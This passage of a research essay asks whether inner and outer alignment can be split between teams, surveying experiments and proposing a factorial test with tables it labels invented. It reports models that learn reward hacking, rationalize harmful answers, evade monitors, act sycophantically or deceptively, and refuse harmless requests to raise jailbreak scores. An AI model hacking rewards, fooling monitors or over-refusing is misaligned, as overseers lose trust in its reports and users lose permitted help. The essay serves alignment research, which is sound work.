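Developers can also try to give a model a stable character before reinforcement learning begins. They write a constitution, a document that explains how the model should behave and sometimes why, and train the model to act on it. If that character lasted through reinforcement learning, a reward that favoured breaking a rule would do less damage.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model character training on a semi-realistic constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems or by hacking the reward in agentic coding tasks. The models with character training learned both behaviours easily, and were only slightly slower than the original model to start answering harmful requests.

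Character training also made some of the misbehaviour harder to oversee. When the trained models gave harmful answers, they rationalized them more often than the original model did, and on some tasks monitors found it harder to catch them hacking. A step meant to improve generalization therefore made the outer problem harder. If separate teams did the character training and the monitoring, the first would not see this problem unless the second reported it.

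Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave the same rules with different justifications. Grounding the rules in a value made little difference to misalignment, honesty or capability, although earlier work suggested that explaining the reasons for rules helps models generalize from them. Similarly, Jose and Stastny found that documents presenting reward hacking as helpful did not protect Llama from the effects of learning to cheat.

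The formula for inoculation suggests why. It assumes that training continues until the model's behaviour under the training prompt matches what the feedback favours, wherever the model started. Under this assumption, earlier character training can delay the result but not prevent it, because it changes only the starting point. Character training might still help a developer who stops reinforcement learning early, or one whose reward conflicts with the constitution only occasionally, unlike the two rewards in this study, which opposed it directly.

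### Repairs found by automated researchers

Developers can also train a model further once it has a fault. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave this work to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor per attempt. The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

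For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not known about. The fixes selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison is uneven because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

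The fixes all added new training instead of correcting the rewards that had originally shaped the models, and the type of training depended on the failure. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer one answer over another, which is new feedback. For jailbreaks, where users disguise harmful requests, the agents combined safety training with direct edits to the part of the model's internal representation associated with refusing.

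Chen and colleagues separated the contributions of the objective and the data by restricting what the agents could change when working on sycophancy.

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Anything | 26.4% |
| Any data, with ordinary fine-tuning plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Public data only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |

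Self-distillation uses a model's own outputs as its training targets. A typical version records the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers when nobody is pressing it to agree, then trains it to assign similar probabilities under pressure. This adds a term to the loss but doesn't require anyone to judge which answer is right. As with the confidence loss in the weak-supervision experiments, whether this is an outer or an inner fix depends on how those terms are defined. The comparison covers one failure in one model, with a single run for each restriction.

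Changing only the data was more effective in another test. Claude Sonnet 5 was limited to creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 2,400 examples brought the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

The repairs may have made the small models worse at following instructions. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check for lost ability could miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

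The repairs also needed a good specification of the failure, because a benchmark that agents optimize is itself an objective and can be wrong in the same ways as a reward. Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2 percent on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on another. Some defenses against jailbreaks raised their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests as well, and a separate check had to reject them.

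Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers could make the repairs last, but some of the original fault may remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared in response to standard questions, and fell to 0.41 percent when the prompt asked for a coding format.

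### Two ways to read these methods

One reading is that these methods separate the two problems. A single short instruction protected GPT-4.1 against three quite different datasets, and adding instructions to clean data interfered little with the task being taught. A team working on generalization could therefore use inoculation without knowing which examples were bad. It would need only a short description of the flaw from the team responsible for the reward, much as each part of Simon's nearly decomposable systems needs only an aggregate summary of the others.

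The need for such methods can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that inner and outer alignment are closely linked. Inoculation is needed only because a flaw in the reward can affect how the model behaves elsewhere. Wichers and colleagues also describe their method as changing the instructions to match the oversight, which is another reason to doubt that such a prompt is an inner-alignment fix.

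Both readings are partly right because they describe the connection under different conditions. In ordinary training, a flaw in the reward can strongly affect what else a model learns. Inoculation can greatly weaken that effect, so its strength depends on how developers train the model and is not fixed by the nature of the two problems. Whether developers can work on inner and outer alignment separately depends on the connection that remains, including any new connection the method creates. Character training created one by making some hacks harder for monitors to catch.

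The case for separation is strongest when developers can name the flaw, because they can then write an instruction or choose benchmarks, and test the model with prompts that resemble the instruction. If nobody has noticed the flaw, the case is at its weakest, because neither team knows what to inoculate against or which benchmarks to use. Finding the flaw usually takes better oversight or a close look at what the trained model does, and both require the two teams to share what they learn.

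## Measuring the connection and dividing the work

Developers can find out how strongly inner and outer alignment depend on each other by testing a fix for each problem, separately and together. They would train four versions of a model, one with neither fix, one with a better reward, one with broader training data, and one with both. They would then put each version in situations that never came up in training and count how often it does something the designers don't want. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design, and it needs only one more version than testing the two fixes separately.

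### Two invented results

The failure rates in this table are invented.

| | Neither fix | Better reward only | Broader data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive fixes | 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Complementary fixes | 40% | 38% | 35% | 5% |

In the additive case, the better reward lowers the failure rate by 20 points with either the old data (40 to 20) or the broader data (25 to 5). The broader data lower it by 15 points with either reward. Two teams could test their fixes months apart and each would measure its own fix's benefit correctly.

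In the complementary case, the better reward lowers the failure rate by only 2 points with the old data but by 30 with the broader data. Using the broader data lowers it by 5 points with the old reward and by 33 with the better one. Teams working separately would see gains of 2 and 5 points and would probably both discard their fixes. The failure rate would then stay at 40 percent, when using both fixes would have reduced it to 5 percent.

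A single number summarizes the difference:

neither − reward only − data only + both.

It is 0 for the additive fixes and −28 for the complementary ones. As with c in the earlier cost function, a negative value means the fixes reinforce each other, and a positive value means they partly duplicate each other.

The two fixes could easily be complementary if the reward is wrong mainly in situations that the training data rarely include. Correcting the reward alone changes few training updates, so it barely reduces failures. Adding more of those situations without correcting the reward gives the model more wrong scores to learn from. The model needs both fixes to get many correct scores in the situations where it used to fail.

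Chance variation makes this case even easier to miss. If the developers test each version in 200 situations, the 95 percent margin of error on the 2-point gain is almost 10 points either way, so the reward team would detect no effect. The margin on the interaction is about 12 points, so an interaction of 28 points would still be detectable. These margins don't include differences between training runs that start from different random values, so the developers also need to train each combination several times.

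### Points or ratios

Whether two fixes interact can depend on whether developers measure improvement in percentage points or as a ratio. In the additive case, the better reward lowers the failure rate by 20 points with either the old or the broader data, so the fixes are independent in points. They interact when improvement is measured as a ratio, because the better reward halves the failure rate with the old data but cuts it to a fifth with the broader data. If each fix had multiplied the rate by the same factor regardless of the other, the version with both would have failed 40 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 12.5 percent of the time, not 5 percent.

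The complementary fixes interact on both scales. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a failure rate of about 33 percent, far above the actual 5 percent.

Points are the natural scale for a developer who wants to know how many failures a fix will prevent. Ratios make more sense if every failure must get past two separate safeguards, because each safeguard then stops some fraction of what reaches it. Developers should choose the scale before seeing the results, or they could pick whichever one makes the problems look separate. The choice doesn't matter if a fix reduces failures on its own but increases them when added to the other fix, because that reversal appears on both scales.

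### Designing a fair test

The test has to judge failures in all four versions by the same standard, which is what the designers want. The training reward can't provide that standard because two of the versions have a different reward. Even when the reward is the same, it can be a poor guide. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares ways of choosing maths problems for reinforcement learning, and finds a correlation of −0.18 between a model's training reward and its later accuracy on other benchmarks. The selection method that ended with the lowest training reward, 0.265, gave the best results on two of those benchmarks.

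New situations also have to include cues from training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that was 90 percent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 2.1 percent of the time, but 43.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for a coding format. In a crossed experiment that used only the standard questions, all four models might appear safe, leaving no interaction to measure.

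Averages can hide interactions too. Averaged across all the questions, misalignment in the coding format rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies of the model on each of three mixtures and found that the pattern was not due to chance. Developers should therefore report failures separately for each type of situation.

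Changing the reward without changing the data is harder, because in reinforcement learning a model produces much of its own training data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives an example from a sorting task that a model could cheat on for some prompts but not others. In one version, the model couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it tried to cheat on all of them and never learned to sort. A method that left the reward alone could not fix this. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detected worked slightly better, because this change to the reward in effect changed the data, increasing the number of prompts on which learning to sort was worthwhile.

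The influence also runs the other way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier problems started reward hacking an average of 70 steps later than those trained on hard ones, probably because they earned more reward from correct answers. Experimenters can limit this confusion by defining "data" as the prompts or levels they supply and recording what the model does with them. They should also keep the amount of training constant. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of cheating examples in their fine-tuning data, they kept the total at 2,000 so they could attribute the differences to the proportion alone.

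Small models are cheaper to train four times, but their results may mislead developers about larger models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful or one-sided answers. They measured how much more each model exploited these users than the others. This difference tended to shrink with model size when models acted as therapists (rank correlation −0.84), but grow with size when they gave general advice (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

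A developer who had tested small models only as therapists would have expected larger ones to be safer in the other two tasks too. Short runs can also mislead. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of its training as a therapist, but then became more exploitative than the two smallest models in its family. Since size can reverse the trend in a single failure, it could also change how two fixes interact. The crossed experiment therefore needs repeating at several sizes.

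### Published experiments that come close

No published study appears to have compared the deployed behaviour of four models trained with neither change, a repair to a faulty reward, a change in the training data, or both. The closest may be Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze experiment, where the benefit of a new reward depended on how much the cheese's position had varied in training. But the original reward was already correct, so the experiment cannot show what happens when broader data expose a model to a faulty reward.

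Other studies fill in part of the table. Langosco and colleagues kept the reward correct and varied the data. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, also assume a correct reward, and compare training methods when only a few levels distinguish the intended goal from a stand-in. They prove that ordinary training can fail if those levels are rare enough. Suppose the distinguishing levels make up 1 percent of training, and training stops once the agent is within 2 percentage points of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner loses at most 1 percentage point, so it counts as fully trained.

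Their remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese then gets more and more levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In theory this rules out the wrong goal, and in experiments it made the failure less common but did not always prevent it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual levels, in which case the adversary could concentrate training where the reward is faulty. This is a good reason to expect data and reward fixes to be complementary, but it doesn't show how large the interaction would be.

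*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) crosses two factors: how closely the type of prompt matches the objective that judges used, and which of three designs the reward model has. It measures the accuracy of the reward models, not the behaviour of models trained on them. When the match was perfect, all three designs scored just under 55 percent on test cases that broke the pattern. Accuracy improved as the match weakened, and a design with separate outputs for different objectives did significantly better than the basic one. A better design was therefore not enough without data that separated the objectives.

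*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares training methods in two versions of a coding environment, only one of which allows models to tamper with the evaluator. When tampering was possible and no remedy was used, the model Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9 percent of the time and solved 1.2 percent of a set of programming problems. When tampering was impossible, the remedies made no measurable difference to coding ability. This design tests other remedies with and without a better reward, but those remedies also change how much the model learns from shortcuts, so they do not represent a separate data fix.

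*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines two fixes for how a model generalizes by mixing the model's descriptions of itself into the training data and adding an inoculation prompt. The combination reduced the misalignment that similar prompts could bring back, although the model still learned the unpopular tastes in its training data. Comparisons like this help developers choose among generalization methods but provide little evidence about how those methods interact with the reward.

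The missing experiment would be easy to run in Khalifa and colleagues' number game, because a program can check the true answer exactly. Researchers could train with either the flawed test file or the true arithmetic check, starting from a model fine-tuned on data with or without cheating examples. Correcting the check and removing the examples might duplicate each other, since a model that learned to cheat from examples would get no reward for it under the true check. The two fixes could still complement each other in tasks where designers can't write an exact check.

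### Choosing a way of working

Four invented sets of failure rates show how a crossed experiment could guide the division of work.

| Neither | Reward only | Data only | Both | Suitable way of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 25% | 5% | In parallel |
| 40% | 25% | 45% | 10% | Reward first, then data |
| 40% | 38% | 35% | 5% | By turns, keeping small gains |
| 40% | 45% | 42% | 5% | Jointly |

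In the second row, the better reward improves results with either dataset, but the broader data improve them only with the better reward. A reward team could therefore make the right choice without waiting for the data team, while a data team that tested against the old reward would reject the broader data. The interaction is −20 points whichever fix comes first, so it doesn't show that the best dataset depends on the reward but not the reverse.

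Taking turns works in the third row if the developer keeps every small gain. Adopting the better reward lowers the rate from 40 to 38 percent, and adding the broader data then lowers it to 5 percent. Taking turns fails if the developer requires an improvement of, say, 10 points before keeping a change. In the last row, each fix makes things worse alone, so a team that tests one at a time will reject both, and it has to test them together to find out that the combination works.

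Testing two options for each fix doesn't cover every reward and dataset a developer might try. A result in the first row justifies parallel work on similar fixes for similar models, but a new architecture or a very different reward would need a new test. Each added fix also doubles the number of versions required. Testing every combination of five fixes takes 32 versions before any repeats, so developers would have to select the pairs that seem most likely to interact.

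### One training run and many

In alignment, Simon's short run could be a single training run and his long run a series of redesigns. During one run, a data team can usually treat the reward as given. Over several redesigns, each new model may exploit different flaws in the reward, and each new reward may lead the next model to learn different goals.

Small effects can then add up. If each redesign makes a reward unreliable in 5 percent of the cases where it was still reliable, and nobody rechecks it, then after ten redesigns it is reliable in only about 60 percent of the cases where it was reliable at first (0.95¹⁰). Teams that worked well in parallel on one model could therefore still need to compare results regularly. Repeating the crossed experiment at each major redesign would give them the kind of occasional summary that Simon's theory calls for.

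Models that keep learning after deployment need more frequent comparisons. A fixed model that generalizes badly will keep doing so until someone replaces it. A model that keeps learning can correct the mistake if it receives the right feedback, and Ngo's framing implies that the speed of correction depends on how quickly new rewards change its goals. This makes the original generalization failure less serious but makes oversight more important, because oversight has to be accurate in every new situation the model enters.

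### Dividing alignment by stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano divides the problem differently, by whether continued learning can correct mistakes in time. A situation is low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining, and the model will adapt to new situations before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. Christiano argues that the main difficulty is then finding a good objective. High-stakes alignment is the remaining problem of avoiding catastrophes that would happen too fast for retraining to help.

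He makes the argument more precise with a bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, k the number of decisions the model makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, within some constant times

ρk√T.

The total can grow over time, but the average shortfall per decision falls in proportion to 1/√T, so going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 lowers the bound on the average to a tenth of its earlier value. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total at stake, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

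Known proofs of such a bound require the loss function to be convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), so that training can't get stuck above the lowest loss. Neural networks don't meet this condition, though Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them. The argument also begins by assuming a perfect objective, which nobody can calculate for real decisions.

One advantage of this division is that the low-stakes assumption is about the world, not the goals of a model nobody has trained yet. Developers can also make the assumption closer to true by adding safeguards that limit what a model can do in one step, which reduces ρ, and by retraining faster, which reduces k. They could then separate the two halves of alignment more easily without learning anything new about how models generalize.

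Low-stakes alignment still includes part of the generalization problem. Christiano concludes that how models generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't "can't be cleanly separated from the rest of outer alignment". He also warns that AI systems could cause great harm through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. A reviewer of the post argues that existing techniques have solved the low-stakes problem. That seems premature, because success with outputs that people can check is weak evidence about outputs they can't.

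### Other ways to divide the problem

Developers could instead divide alignment by context, giving one team the whole problem of training a reliable coding agent and another that of training a safe medical adviser. Any way of splitting the abstract problem is likely to separate parts that depend on each other in at least some contexts. Giving each team a complete case avoids this and lets the team use details that a general solution would have to ignore.

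Dividing the work by context keeps the reward and data for each task together, but it creates new dependencies between tasks because one set of parameters often serves many contexts. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, for example, learning to cheat on code changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. Using a separate model for each task would reduce these dependencies, but it would mean giving up a general model.

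A more modest change would keep the division but describe it in terms of feedback quality and data distribution. Even without a theory of what a model is trying to do, developers can check whether their feedback was right and which situations it covered. These terms also suit the crossed experiment, which varies both. They leave out inductive bias, though, so they would not explain why two models trained on the same feedback and data behave differently.

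In *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, Daniel C explains that the degrees of freedom of a problem's parts, meaning the choices left open, add up when the parts are independent and multiply when they are not. Similarly, a safe is easier to open if each dial clicks at its correct setting than if you can only test the whole combination.

Daniel C adds that researchers can't choose which parts are independent, because the problem determines that. Daniel C's own proposal separates what designers can decide before an AI has a model of the world from what they can decide once they can inspect that model. It covers only systems with distinct components for modelling the world, searching for plans and selecting goals. Even in these systems, Daniel C describes the goal component as entangled with the other two and recommends designing those two with the goal component in mind. The proposal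 therefore needs the same kind of coordination as the division into outer and inner alignment.

### Hubinger's case in 2025

Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the terms, still separates inner from outer alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He now describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models don't generalize in misaligned ways. In his view, developers had not yet faced the outer problem, because people could still review what models were doing and understand it. They had faced the inner problem only in an easy form, because misaligned models had been bad at hiding their misalignment.

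That judgment about oversight is almost a year old. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expresses a similar view in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He describes current work as "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

Hubinger's reasoning also connects the two problems. He thinks good generalization is easy to achieve when people can check how a model has generalized and why. If models become too capable to oversee, developers may no longer be able to make those checks, which would make the inner problem harder. Inner alignment therefore depends strongly on outer alignment, though this dependence involves how developers find and fix failures as well as what a reward teaches.

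It could also make some ways of working less reliable. Taking turns requires developers to recognize failures after each round, and Hubinger thinks this will probably get harder as models improve if developers judge only behaviour. He sees interpretability as one way to keep detecting those failures. He also wants developers to be able to "one-shot" alignment when they can't reliably evaluate the results, by designing a training process they can trust before they run it. The evidence would come from model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what to look for. The crossed experiment would suit model organisms because researchers could count failures accurately, but the measured interaction might not carry over to a model that hides its goals better.

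He uses the division between outer and inner alignment to explain why alignment is difficult, but his research priorities follow it less closely. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge difficult outputs, belongs mostly to the outer problem, and research on predicting generalization belongs mostly to the inner one. But he wants interpretability to reveal misalignment during training, which would help with both problems by improving the feedback and the developers' knowledge of what a model has learned. With one-shot training, developers would have to get both right at once.

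### How laboratories divide the work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, lists specification gaming and goal misgeneralization separately but traces both to the specification given to the model, which is incorrect in the first case and not specific enough in the second. A team correcting the specification might therefore have to work on both problems.

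Published training methods often divide the work by task. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in stages. The first stage trains on human preferences using a learned reward model, and later stages train on mathematics and code using programs that check answers or run the code. The developers chose first-stage prompts to fit the reward model, because prompts unlike its training data often made training unstable or caused training to collapse. Leaving maths prompts in that stage lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2 percent. Larger reward models performed better on unfamiliar outputs.

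This method takes the tasks in order but chooses each task's reward and data together. In terms of the crossed experiment, broader data could do harm until the developers had a reward model that could judge that data. The evidence concerns training stability and test scores, so it doesn't show that the same pattern holds for misaligned goals.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers divided the work by failure, and the agents working on each failure could usually change both the training objective and the data. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines separate a model's reasoning from the graders that reward it. Neither document describes how the company organizes its staff, but both divide the work in ways other than by outer and inner alignment.
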